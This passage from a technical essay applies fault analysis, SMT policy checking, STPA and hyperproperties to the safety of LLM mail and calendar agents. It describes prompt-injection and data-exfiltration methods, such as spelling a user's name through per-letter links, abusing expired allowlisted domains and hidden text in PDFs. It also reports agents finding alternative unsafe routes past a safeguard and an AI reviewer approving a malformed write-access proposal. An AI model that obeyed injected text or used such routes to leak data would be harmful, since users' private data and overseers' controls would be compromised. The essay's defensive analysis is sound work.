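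A framework that refuses every action satisfies the policy, so a guarantee that nothing forbidden happens doesn't show that the system does anything useful. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Although this is only one study, it supports the choice to analyse all routes together.

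Analysts can extend the assumption to other components. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) treats language-model outputs, random numbers, clock times and the decisions of human counsellors as one arbitrary sequence of answers. If the mail agent's approver may also answer anything, A is no longer a fault and {L, A} shrinks to {L}, so the redesigned agent has a single point of failure. Whether this assumption about the approver is too pessimistic depends on the evidence that approvers read what they approve.

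The analysis can also include the real language model. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), a program describes each state to the language model, records the action the language model chooses, and builds a model of the resulting behaviour. A model checker then computes the probability of reaching a bad state. Querying the language model took most of the time. The method suits small tasks in which the choice depends only on the current state. The mail agent would need a separate state for every mail a stranger might write, and the company would have to repeat the analysis whenever it changed the language model.

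### One fault variable for all misbehaviour

A simpler option is to add a single fault variable, M: the model issues a call nobody asked for. In the formal model, the language model can then try to send a record to an outsider only if M is true. The three treatments give different minimal cut sets for the same software:

| Treatment of the language model | Original design | Fetch tool also behind the label check |
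|---|---|---|
| One listed failure mode, I | {T, I, L, A} | {T, I, L, A} |
| Any call at any time | {W}, {L, A} | {L, A}, {L, W} |
| Fault variable M | {M, W}, {M, L, A} | {M, L, A}, {M, L, W} |

With M on the fault list, the original design no longer has a minimal cut set of order one. The company could now claim that no single fault leaks a record, even though the agent has not changed. The allowlist still includes an outsider's website, and one persuasive email may still be enough to send a record there.

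The A320 analysis shows the same effect with a human operator. In one run, the pilot forgets the electric pump and both engines fail. That run violated the requirement of at least three failures, but it would have met the requirement if the analysts had counted the forgotten pump as a failure.

M is less like a dead battery than like the rain in the cellar example, which a cautious analysis assumes will happen and leaves out of the cut set. Batteries don't die because someone is trying to make them fail, but anyone who can write to the mail agent can try to cause M as often as they like. In the AgentCheck tests, none of the five configurations passed more than eight of the ten scenarios in which a tool's reply contained an instruction to send data to an attacker.

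It is also hard to say when M is true. The calendar assistant was supposed to send its mail to Bob, so M is false on a natural reading, yet the private detail still leaks. A broader definition, such as "the model does something it should not", would cover this case but again need the missing specification.

Treating M as a variable is still useful in a second analysis. If every minimal cut set contains M, as here, a model that never misbehaved would keep the records safe even with all the other faults present. A team that trains the model would benefit from knowing this. The safety case can state both results, provided that claims about single faults come from the analysis in which M is true from the start, which again gives {W} and {L, A}. Counting the absence of M as a safeguard would require evidence of how rarely M occurs and of whether the text that misleads the agent also misleads its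 monitor.

### Accidents in which no component fails

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards, starts from an objection to fault analysis as a whole. Leveson and Thomas argue in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every component meets its requirements. Their examples include the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

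An STPA analyst first decides which losses to prevent, then draws the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) gives four cases: the controller issues the command in the wrong context, fails to issue it when needed, issues it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time. For the mail agent's command to send a mail, the analyst would find that the agent could send a record to an outsider or fail to send a customer a warning. The analyst then looks for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe case, whether or not a component has failed.

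Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, say that in every comparison so far it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more. For details of the comparisons, they point to STPA's own workshops. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, acknowledged that STPA lacked a formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc.

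The disagreement is partly about what "failure" means. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, counts it as a service failure when a system does the wrong thing because its specification described its function badly. By that definition, the lander failed, even though its software met its requirements.

An accident without faults appears as an empty cut set, which is then the only minimal cut set because it is a subset of all the others. For example, the counterexamples for the calendar assistant without any rules contain working tools, an ordinary request and no fault. Fault-combination analysis therefore covers accidents in which nothing breaks, and the first check, with all faults switched off, looks for the accidents that STPA is concerned with.

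This answers the objection only for behaviour that is in the model. If engineers had modelled the lander with sensors that may give false signals while the legs unfold, a model checker could have found the accident. But the software requirements omitted these signals, so checking a model built from those requirements would have produced a proof of safety. According to the slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, software-related accidents usually come from flawed requirements, including ones that don't provide for some conditions in the environment.

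Assuming that a component can output anything can make up for some of this ignorance. Engineers whose model let the leg sensors report anything at any time would have found the early shutdown without knowing about the false signals. They would also have had to decide what else the software should check before it stops the engines, such as the altitude.

No such assumption helps with things that are missing from the model. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The device worked as designed, but on Washington state ferries the cars moved with their engines off, and tow trucks had to pull them ashore. A model checker could have found this problem only if the model allowed the surface under the car to move, and an engineer who thought to include that would have had little need for a model checker to find the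 problem.

STPA doesn't guarantee against this either, but its questions help people look beyond the components. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic search for hazards, a safety case cannot establish with high certainty that no significant risk is missing. Doshi and colleagues use the two methods in sequence. They list the people the calendar assistant affects, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. They then turn privacy for the user and timely notice for the other attendees into requirements, and those requirements into exact rules about data and the order of calls, which an automatic search can check.

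*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an entry for each of the four cases for every listed command. A language model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the analysis from skipping a case for a listed command, but a command that nobody listed gets no entries.

An empty cut set also calls for a different repair from a single point of failure, which engineers usually fix by adding a spare. A second computer running the lander's software would have shut down the engines at the same moment as the first.

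## How are tools and permissions written into the model?

Under the arbitrary-output assumption, only the tools and permissions limit what an agent can do, so the formal model has to describe them accurately. The mail agent's model describes them very briefly. For example, the variable W records only whether the allowlist is correct or too wide. A real allowlist is text with wildcards and exceptions, and a program can check from that text whether the list is too wide.

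### A policy as a formula

A permission policy is a list of rules about requests. A request has several fields, such as the tool, the website and the method, which is GET for reading a page and POST for submitting data. Each rule becomes a condition on these fields. In many policy languages, a request may go ahead if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does. With allow rules A1, A2, … and deny rules D1, D2, …, the whole policy becomes one formula about a request r:

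Allowed(r) = (A1(r) OR A2(r) OR …) AND NOT (D1(r) OR D2(r) OR …)

Suppose the mail agent's company wants the fetch tool to contact only the websites of one supplier. An administrator writes a single allow rule:

Allowed(r) = tool is fetch AND method is GET AND site ends with "supplier.example"

The supplier owns the name "supplier.example" and every name that ends with ".supplier.example", including the dot in front. The company's requirement therefore forbids these requests:

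Forbidden(r) = tool is fetch AND NOT (site is "supplier.example" OR site ends with ".supplier.example")

The policy violates the requirement if some request makes both formulas true:

Allowed(r) AND Forbidden(r)

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for such a request. SMT solvers extend the satisfiability solvers used in bounded model checking from true-or-false variables to numbers and text. Here the solver can return a GET request to "badsupplier.example", a name that has the right ending but that anyone could have registered. This request demonstrates that the policy as written contains fault W.

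The administrator repairs the policy by replacing its last condition with the bracket from the second formula. The combined formula then requires the bracket to be both true and false, so the solver reports that no solution exists. This result covers site names of every length, whereas a tester could try only some names.

The same kind of query can compare two versions of a policy. "New(r) AND NOT Old(r)" has a solution if the new version permits something that the old one refused. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), which introduces a verifier for a policy language called CEL, gives an example with ports, the numbered entry points for network connections. A policy permits ports 80 and 443 in production. An agent shortens it to "production and port 80, or port 443", without brackets around the two ports. The word "production" then restricts only port 80, so the new policy opens port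 443 outside production too. A reader could easily miss this, and so could tests that try only production requests.

### From cloud storage to agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, was using such queries before language models called tools. John Backes and colleagues described its system, Zelkova, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). Zelkova turns an access policy into a formula about who is asking, what they want to do, and which resource they want to use. It can then determine whether one policy permits more than another, or whether a policy opens stored files to the public. The title of a 2022 paper by Neha Rungta, *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*, indicates the later scale.

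In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, Watson (2026) builds on earlier work on AWS policies for rented servers, identities and file storage, and presents agent permissions as the same problem in a new setting. He argues that permission review breaks down at the scale of agents, and uses the SMT solver Z3 to reason about changes in what a long-running agent may do. His first example is a containment query, which checks whether one set of permissions lies inside another. More specialized questions are further formulas over the same encoding.

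The encoding covers the policies of OpenShell, an open-source program from NVIDIA (2026) for running agents. OpenShell isolates the agent in a sandbox, and a separate supervisor checks its outbound requests and controls its access to credentials. A policy prover checks whether the agent's permissions stay within a limit set by the organization. According to NVIDIA, if they do not, the prover returns a specific action that exceeds the limit.

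The prover is useful mainly because settings interact. *Policy Prover*, third-party documentation for the tool, lists network rules, file paths and process settings among the parts of a policy. In one of its examples, the root folder is read-only, but a writable folder attached inside it overrides that setting. In another, a wildcard in a port range widens a narrow allowlist. Each setting looks reasonable alone, and the prover searches for a request that the combined settings wrongly allow.

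The best available test result comes from NVIDIA's own experiment, reported in Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*. Challenger agents tried to obtain write access to a protected code repository over ten half-hour sessions and two lasting two hours each. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and mistakenly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and nothing was written to the repository.

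The first safeguard failed once, and the second one worked. This is only one observation of the second safeguard, and it may not be evidence about the prover, because software can reject a malformed policy without reasoning about permissions. The experiment does support having a second check after an AI reviewer.

### What a proof about the policy leaves out

The prover examines only the policy, not the software that enforces it. If OpenShell's supervisor matched site names differently from the formula, the agent could make a request that the proof had ruled out. Moon and Varshney, by contrast, proved that the code of an agent framework obeys a policy.

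NVIDIA also sells a design called Sentry, which enforces access policies on separate hardware and can isolate an agent within milliseconds. This second layer helps if the software layer breaks, but if both layers load the same mistaken policy, the mistake is a common cause that defeats both.

The formula may also omit parts of the policy language. An early version of OpenShell's ceiling check did not yet model deny rules, controls on individual tools, or limits on query parameters, the part of a web address after the question mark. Its developers made the check treat such rules as unsupported instead of ignoring them. Ignoring a deny rule in the ceiling would make the solver overestimate what the organization accepts, so the check could approve a dangerous policy. Ignoring one in the agent's policy would make the solver overestimate what the agent may do, which at worst causes a false alarm.

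A third gap is that classifying permissions as "read" or "write" does not capture whether they let data leak. OpenShell can let an agent read from an approved service while blocking writes to it, which protects the service's data but does not by itself keep the company's data secret. The mail agent's fetch tool leaks a record by reading a page, because the request sends the record as part of the page's address. A proof that the agent has only read access would therefore not rule out this hazard.

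### Permitted calls in a harmful order

Each query so far concerns a single request. The GitHub leak took two requests, one to read private files and one to publish them, and forbidding either would also stop much of a coding agent's work. A rule to prevent the leak has to refer to what happened earlier, so the policy formula needs to become part of a transition system.

For the mail agent, the general form of the rule is

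next out = out OR (loaded AND the request reaches an outsider AND Allowed(request))

"Loaded" keeps information from earlier requests, which a single-request query cannot do. The earlier version of this rule was a hand-made summary that used the combinations of L, A and W instead of Allowed. Because Allowed is the policy's own formula, engineers can now change a permission and repeat the search without rewriting the rest of the model.

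The model also needs two facts about each tool: what its reply adds to the language model's text, and who can see what the tool sends. These are the facts for the calendar assistant of Doshi and colleagues:

| Tool | What it adds to the text | Who can see what it sends |
|---|---|---|
| List events | all events and their details | nobody else |
| Change an event | a reply about the change | people who share the event |
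| Send mail | a reply about the mail | the recipient |

The second row is easy to overlook. If Bob's calendar shows the changed meeting, the assistant could disclose the medical appointment in the meeting's new description without sending any mail.

Harmful sequences can also run through several agents. In an example from *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, an essay on a security blog, one agent retrieves personal data and passes it to another that can write to a public channel, though neither agent has a defect. The essay proposes storing agents, tools, permissions and data flows as a graph, then repeatedly checking whether any path leads from an untrusted source to a powerful tool. This check takes little enough computation to run whenever the system changes. But the mail agent always has a path from a stranger's mail to the fetch tool, even with a perfect allowlist, so a graph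 that omits the conditions on each connection will flag the good design as well as the bad one.

### Two specifications for the calendar assistant

The STPA analysis of the calendar assistant gave Doshi and colleagues two requirements, privacy for the user and timely notice for the other attendees. The first limits notifications to "essential" details, a word that a program cannot check. The exact specifications are:

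1. The details of an event are private to people who do not attend it. Information derived from private information is at least as private. No mail may contain data that is private to its recipient, though the user may confirm the privacy labels.
2. A mail to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

Bob does not attend the medical appointment, so the first specification forbids the mail that disclosed it. The second requires the assistant to write to Bob because the assistant moved his meeting. The two can conflict. A strict rule that refuses all mail after the assistant has listed the events would keep every detail private, but Bob would still arrive at noon, unaware that the meeting had moved.

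The paper therefore proposes four kinds of rule. Some forbid a flow, such as private data going into an email. Some require a flow, such as one notification per attendee. Others permit a flow without asking the user, such as the first notification after a change. The rest require the user to confirm, for instance when it is unclear whether an email should include a private detail.

These rules need labels, but the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, provides only minimal, optional annotations and advises treating tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues propose making three labels compulsory: what a tool can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its output is trustworthy. A rule could then block data marked "private" from flowing to any tool marked as able to write externally. If a tool marks data as "unsure", the rule could require asking the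 user.

The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in relational logic that comes with an automatic search. Their model contains execution steps, tools and messages, and each message has labels for confidentiality and integrity. The condition "private_leak" becomes true when private data reaches a tool that should not have it. Safeguards, such as a user confirmation or a declaration that the data is public, are steps in the run.

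The search found leaks without the rules and none with the rules and safeguard steps. The rules still allowed safe runs, including one in which the assistant creates an event, reschedules it and notifies the participants.

Doshi and colleagues present these results as preliminary. The search covered only runs up to a fixed length. Alloy users often assume that most design mistakes show up in small examples. That is a sensible reason to search small examples first, but it does not rule out a leak that takes more steps. They also built the model by hand, and they had only planned the software that would intercept real tool calls, so the results apply to a design and not to a working system.

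The labels are the weakest point. The paper considers labels on in-house tools probably trustworthy. For tools from an open market, it suggests limiting agents to tools from trusted vendors or certifying the labels, and perhaps one day checking some labels against the tools' code.

Adding two fault variables would show how much depends on this. One would mean that an event has the wrong label, and the other that the user confirms a mail without reading it. Under the first specification, each fault is a single point of failure, because a private detail can get out if its label fails to mark it as private or if the user wrongly authorizes it. The original mail agent is safer on its mail route because every mail needs both a clean label and an approval. But asking about every mail makes inattentive approval more likely, and the paper warns that excessive notifications lead to habituation. Its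 design requires confirmation only when a decision could lead to a loss, which saves the user's attention but leaves nobody to notice a wrong label.

### When permissions can create permissions

These models have a fixed set of tools and a fixed number of people and programs that hold permissions. Agents can add to both. NVIDIA warns that they may download code, build tools, request more privileges and start other agents. A safety engineer would want to know whether any sequence of these steps could give a person or program a permission they should not have.

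Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this question in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represented permissions as a table with a row for every user or program, a column for everything it might access, and rights such as "read" or "own" in the cells. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then makes one or more elementary changes, such as entering or deleting a right, or creating or removing a row or column. One command might be

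share(x, y, f): if x has "own" for f, enter "read" for f in y's row

A right leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a table cell that did not contain it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak.

Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row. The rights in that row record the symbol on the square and, if the machine is there, the machine's state. Other rights link the rows in tape order. Each step of the machine becomes a command, which creates a new row if the machine needs more tape. One special right appears only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any Turing machine halts, which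 is known to be impossible.

Restrictions on the commands can make the question decidable:

- If no command creates a row or column, only finitely many tables are possible, and a search can in principle visit them all.
- If each command makes just one elementary change, the 1976 paper gives an algorithm. The restriction is severe, because creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two changes.
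- In the take-grant model, programs pass on rights by a few fixed rules. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the size of the system.

Harrison and Ruzzo later proved that even if commands cannot take rights away, whether a right can leak is still undecidable when a command may check two rights, but becomes decidable when it may check only one.

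The mail agent belongs in the first group because its model has a fixed set of tools and its allowlist has only two states. If an agent can start others without limit, engineers can still prove particular designs safe, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for every design. They might treat all the agents it starts as one agent with every permission any of them could receive. If this combined agent cannot leak a record, the separate ones cannot either, as long as an extra permission never prevents a leak. The drawback is spurious counterexamples, in which one agent uses information that only another could have.

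A fixed ceiling makes the prediction unnecessary. If software outside the agents refuses every change that would exceed the ceiling, no sequence of changes can exceed it, however many agents there are. Every new agent must be subject to the same check from the moment it starts.

### Secrets that show only in a comparison

The variable "out" expresses "no customer record leaves the company" as a condition on a single run, so it misses mails that reveal a secret without containing it. Suppose the calendar assistant moves Bob's meeting to three o'clock if the user's noon appointment is at the dentist, and to four o'clock if it is at the clinic. Neither mail mentions the appointment, and each run looks harmless when examined alone, but someone who knows the pattern can work out where the user is going.

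Secrecy therefore concerns pairs of runs. If two runs differ only in the secret, the outsider must see the same thing in both. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider called requirements on sets of runs "hyperproperties". Engineers have to choose the calendar assistant's secret carefully. Bob will learn that the meeting has moved, so he can guess that something came up at noon. The useful requirement compares two runs in which an appointment has the same time but different titles.

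A model checker that examines one run at a time can still test this if the model contains two copies of the system. Both copies start in the same state except for the title and receive the same user commands. The hazard is that Bob's mails differ between the copies. A counterexample is then a single run of the doubled system, which shows both versions side by side. Doubling the variables can square the number of states, so the search may take far longer.

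The analysis can represent the language model with the placeholder function that Rushby used for his two controllers. The model may be any function, but if both copies receive the same text and the same random numbers, they produce the same output. Without this constraint, each copy could emit anything independently, so the mails could differ for reasons unrelated to the title, and every design that lets the model write to Bob would fail. Comparing the sets of possible mails in each case is no better, because if the model may write anything whatever it has read, the two sets are equal and such a design passes.

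Under this assumption, the check fails if the title enters the language model's text before the model composes the mail, since an unknown function might use any part of what it receives. Doshi and colleagues mention two defences. Masking unrelated events before the assistant writes to Bob passes the check if the title has not influenced the new meeting time either. Using a preapproved template for the mail fails if the language model still fills in the time, because the choice between three and four o'clock can reveal the secret.

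Labels take less computation to check, because a model checker can follow them through a single run instead of comparing two. If everything the language model writes inherits the strictest label among the texts it has read, the labels catch the dependence on the title. But they also block every mail to Bob once the assistant has read the appointment, even a mail that would have been the same in both runs. Other methods pass on a label only when the labelled text seems to have influenced the output. This permits more useful work, but Doshi and colleagues object that some of these methods rely on unreliable inference, which leaves gaps.

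### Whose authority does the agent use?

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write in its own folder so it could record usage statistics. The folder also held the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. Every permission check had worked, but the compiler had used its own authority to carry out a request from a user who had no right to write to that file.

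An agent that works for one person and reads text from another is in the same position. The first step in modelling this is to record whose authority a request uses. IBM's identity system for OpenShell, as Biometric Update describes it, can keep the person as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor" in the audit record. Another product, HashiCorp's Vault, can issue credentials that soon expire and open only certain resources. In the formula, subject and actor become two more fields of the request, and a cautious policy requires that both have permission:

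Allowed(r) = the subject may do r AND the actor may do r

This rule would have protected the billing file, because the user who named it did not have permission to write to it. It does not protect the mail agent's records, because the subject is an employee who may read records and send mail, the actor is an agent with the same rights, and neither field identifies the stranger whose message prompted the leak.

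The formal model also needs a field for the source of each detail in the request. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* suggests the rule that an agent should never pass untrusted input to a tool that can write. This is too strict for a customer service agent, because the reply address normally comes from the customer's own mail. A better rule might permit that address but require any record in the reply to belong to the same customer. The software can check this only if it knows where the address and the record came from. It loses that information if a language model writes both as fresh text, but keeps it if the language model picks a customer number and the tool looks up the address and record. Doshi and colleagues also plan to add identity, scope and origin to their labels, partly to detect excessive delegation.

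### Permissions that change during a task

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a feature, off by default, that lets an agent propose a narrow change to its network policy after OpenShell refuses one of its requests. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal, and an approved change takes effect in the same sandbox while the agent keeps working. The developer approves a structured rule, with the agent's explanation serving only as context. The explanation therefore cannot widen what the rule permits, though it could persuade the developer to approve a rule that is too wide.

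The policy therefore becomes part of the formal model's state. The mail agent's model already covers one such change, because W may turn true at any step. A developer who approves a bad site halfway through a run causes the same leak as an administrator who lists it at the start.

Comparing each new policy with the previous one shows the developer what the change adds. But twenty approvals that each add one harmless-looking site can together produce an allowlist that nobody would have approved all at once. Comparing every new policy with a fixed limit on what any policy may allow prevents this drift, as long as nobody raises the limit in small steps as well.

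Checking each policy separately, however thoroughly, can miss a leak that spans a policy change. Suppose the ceiling forbids any policy that lets the agent both read customer records and contact outside websites. In the morning, the agent may read records but not fetch pages. At noon, a developer withdraws access to the records and lets the fetch tool contact any site. Both policies satisfy the ceiling, but the agent still has the records in its context and can send them out in the afternoon. A query about either policy finds nothing wrong. A search of the transition system finds the leak in a few steps, because "loaded" stays true after the permission is withdrawn.

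*The Agent Access Model*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, avoids such changes within a task. It proposes a ratchet that removes permissions after certain events and returns them only in a newly authorized task. If reading a customer record were one of those events, the agent would lose the fetch tool for the rest of the task. Reviewers can approve wider permissions only for future tasks. An agent that needs an unexpected website must therefore wait for a new task, whereas NVIDIA's agent can continue as soon as the developer agrees.

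The ratchet also makes the analysis easier. Because permissions can only shrink, and removing one can only rule out possible runs, a proof that no leak is possible with the starting permissions covers the whole task. The proof for the next task begins with "loaded" set to false, which is correct only if the agent starts that task without text, notes or files from the previous one.

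## How can the analysis cover inputs that nobody controls?

A company decides which permissions its agent has, but not what strangers write to the agent or who runs the websites it contacts. Engineers usually treat such outside influences cautiously, assuming that the environment may do anything the formal model does not exclude. They then exclude what they believe cannot happen. Each exclusion removes some spurious counterexamples and adds an assumption to the safety case.

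### A customer's email address

Suppose the mail agent is allowed to send a customer's record to the address stored for that customer. Whether this is a leak depends on who reads mail at that address, which is a fact about the environment.

If the model lets the address belong to anyone at any moment, the model checker returns a run in which an ordinary reply reaches a thief. It finds such a run for every design that lets the agent answer customers, so the result does not help to choose between them. Most of these runs are also spurious, because a thief does not gain control of an address without some cause.

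If the model instead assumes that the stored address always belongs to the customer, the search finds no leak of this kind. But a thief can make that assumption false by writing to the company in a customer's name and asking it to store a new address.

In a better model, the address can change only through a change request, which strangers can prompt. The counterexample then includes the step in which the agent enters the thief's address, which suggests a repair, such as confirming every change at the old address. The environment is still hostile, but it is limited to actions an outsider could really take.

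The A300 designers were wrong about how fast an aircraft can roll, but nobody was trying to break their assumption. By contrast, someone may profit from breaking an assumption about the mail agent's correspondents. A reviewer should therefore ask who could break each such assumption and how much effort it would take. The absence of failures so far is weak evidence that an assumption will hold if nobody has yet had a reason to break it.

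### Requirements that must hold in every environment

In *Module Checking* (1996), Kupferman and Vardi developed a theory of systems that do not control their environment. They call a system closed if its own state completely determines its behaviour, and open if its behaviour also depends on an environment. An open system behaves differently in each environment, and in *Module Checking Revisited* they say that all of these behaviours should satisfy the requirement.

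Ordinary model checking can check a requirement such as "no customer record leaves the company" against every possible environment. If the requirement holds in every run of a model whose environment may do anything, it also holds in any particular environment, which produces only some of those runs. *Module checking* proves that checking against every environment is equivalent to ordinary model checking for all requirements that describe runs one at a time. The search for cut sets therefore needs no new theory.

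The difference appears when a requirement concerns what must remain possible. An agent could avoid leaks by refusing every request, so the company also requires that a reply to a customer always be possible. Suppose the agent stops all outgoing mail for an hour whenever a suspicious message arrives. An ordinary model checker confirms the requirement, because from every state there is some run in which the suspicious messages stop and the reply goes out. But in an environment where a stranger sends a suspicious message every half hour, the agent can never reply.

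Checking such requirements against every environment can be much harder. For CTL, a common language for stating what can and must happen, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case computing time grows exponentially. Existing tools handle the most common forms of requirement correctly or can easily be adjusted to do so, including "a reply is always possible".

### Why text is harder than a sensor reading

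Engineers can let an altimeter reading take any value in a range, and the control program's code determines what happens next. A formal model could similarly let a stranger's email be any finite string of characters. But the email's effect on the language model depends on its meaning, and no formula turns a text into the tool call that follows it.

Some verification methods can work with a model that leaves details open, and they return "unknown" when the answer depends on those details. *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking* describes how to then check whether any way of filling in the details could satisfy the requirement and whether any way could violate it. The requirement fails if no way can satisfy it and holds if no way can violate it. Otherwise, the engineers need a more detailed model. A specialist can supply the missing details for a brake valve,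 but nobody can supply them for how a language model will respond to every possible mail. The arbitrary-output assumption avoids this problem by allowing every response.

Text also differs from a sensor reading because data and instructions arrive through the same channel. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that language models cannot reliably rank instructions by their source. He had earlier coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equally dependable way to keep the two apart.

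Developers have tried to recognise malicious text instead. Willison (2025) recounts in *Prompt injection* how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks that could adapt after each failure. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the 500 human participants in a contest defeated them all. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack let through 71% of the automated adaptive ones.

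Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, define the attacker's role precisely enough that a formal model could copy it. A gateway between the agent and its tools delivers each reply unchanged, adds text before or after it, or replaces it. The attacker can adapt to what the agent does, but cannot alter the language model, its system instructions or the tools' code. An attack counts as successful only if a separate program finds actual harm in the tool calls and the resulting state. On four agent programs in practical use, average success rates reached 93.9%. However, the attacker also wrote the user's messages in those tests, so the figure may overstate what a stranger could do to a mail agent that works for an honest employee.

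More recent results look better for the defence. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that none of 720 prompt injection attempts, based on 72 scenarios, had succeeded against three of its models in "auto mode", a setting that reviews an agent's actions automatically instead of asking the user about each one. Anthropic commissioned the test from another company, and Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a running collection on his blog, wants more independent confirmation. Even if the result holds up, the 72 scenarios are only a sample of what strangers can write. They may justify counting the language model's resistance as one safeguard among several, but they don't justify removing prompt injection from the environment in the analysis, because attackers will keep trying to get past that resistance.

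### Recording who wrote a text

A formal model that cannot represent what a text means can still label it trusted or untrusted according to who wrote it. These two labels cover every possible text, so the model can let the environment send anything while the rules about tool calls depend only on the label. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this idea to a coding agent that works inside a company. Software filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and people review the cases in which the filter wrongly excluded something.

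Such errors are unavoidable because the label ignores content. Most strangers who write to the mail agent are customers with ordinary questions, and an agent that could not read their mail would be useless. A trusted person can also pass on untrusted text. Willison describes an attack on the note-taking product Notion in which a user asks the agent to summarise a PDF that contains text hidden in white on a white background. The user supplied the file, but someone else wrote it, so a label that records only who supplied it would be wrong. The calendar assistant disclosed a medical appointment even though all the text it had read came from its own user and tools.

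A secret can also leak when every step obeys a rule about origin. Anthropic's Claude chat could open only web addresses that the user had entered, that its search tool had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. This prevented it from composing an address that contained private data. Ayush Paul then built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and instructions for the agent to spell out the user's name by following the links. Every address came from the website and none contained private data, but the sequence of visits revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The calendar assistant's choice between three and four o'clock revealed an appointment in the same way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

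### The lethal trifecta as a cut set

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule for people who combine tools without formal analysis. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. Willison thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three.

The trifecta closely resembles a minimal cut set of order three, except that its members are features working as their designers intended. In a fault analysis of such an agent, the minimal cut set is empty because the leak needs no fault. To find the trifecta, an analyst would replace the fault variables with feature variables, which keep one value for a whole run, and look for the smallest sets of features that make the hazard reachable.

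The answer depends on what the model assumes about the language model:

| What can make the language model request a leak | Minimal set of features |
|---|---|
| only a stranger's text | private data, untrusted content, outside communication |
| anything | private data, outside communication |

Under the arbitrary-output assumption, a leak does not require untrusted content, because the language model may send out a record whatever it has read. The calendar assistant leaked data without an attacker, which shows that this matters in practice. The trifecta is correct for the narrower hazard of an attacker stealing data, because untrusted content gives the attacker a way in.

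So the three ways of breaking the trifecta need different evidence. A company that removes the private data or the outside communication can defend its claim without knowing anything about the language model. If it removes the untrusted content, it also has to argue that the language model will not leak data by mistake.

### Does removing one feature remove the hazard?

Willison considers outside communication the easiest feature to restrict, since an agent without private data or outside text is often useless. He also warns that the ways to communicate are almost limitless, since even a request for an image or a link that the user clicks can carry data. His blog records several products whose makers had restricted this feature:

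| Product | Restriction | What an outsider could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce AgentForce (September 2025) | images load only from listed domains | a listed domain that had expired and was free to register |
| Google Antigravity (November 2025) | the browser opens only listed domains | a listed service that records incoming requests for anyone |
| Claude Cowork (January 2026) | network traffic goes only to listed domains | the outsider's own account at a listed domain |
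| Microsoft Copilot Cowork (May 2026) | without approval, mail goes only to the user's own inbox | images in that mail, which load from outside when the user opens it |

All four agents could still communicate with the outside, so none of these cases refutes the trifecta. They show how hard it is to know that this ability has been removed. Each restriction depended on an assumption about the environment, such as "no outsider controls a listed domain", which an outsider could make false for the price of a domain name or an account. In the mail agent, each of these failures would count as fault W, the allowlist that is too wide. The Claude Cowork case also shows that W needs a more careful definition, because the domain belonged to a trusted company and only the account was the attacker's.

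A stricter restriction can prevent one hazard and still leave another. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits the outgoing requests that could carry private data. Willison approves of it because fixed rules enforce the limits, rather than an AI system that an attacker might also mislead. OpenAI states that malicious text can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and make its answers wrong. A user who acts on a wrong answer could still be harmed.

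### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta concerns only theft of data. An attacker might also want the agent to delete files or make a payment, and Meta's rule covers these cases by widening two of the three features. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of the following in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
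- it can change state or communicate externally.

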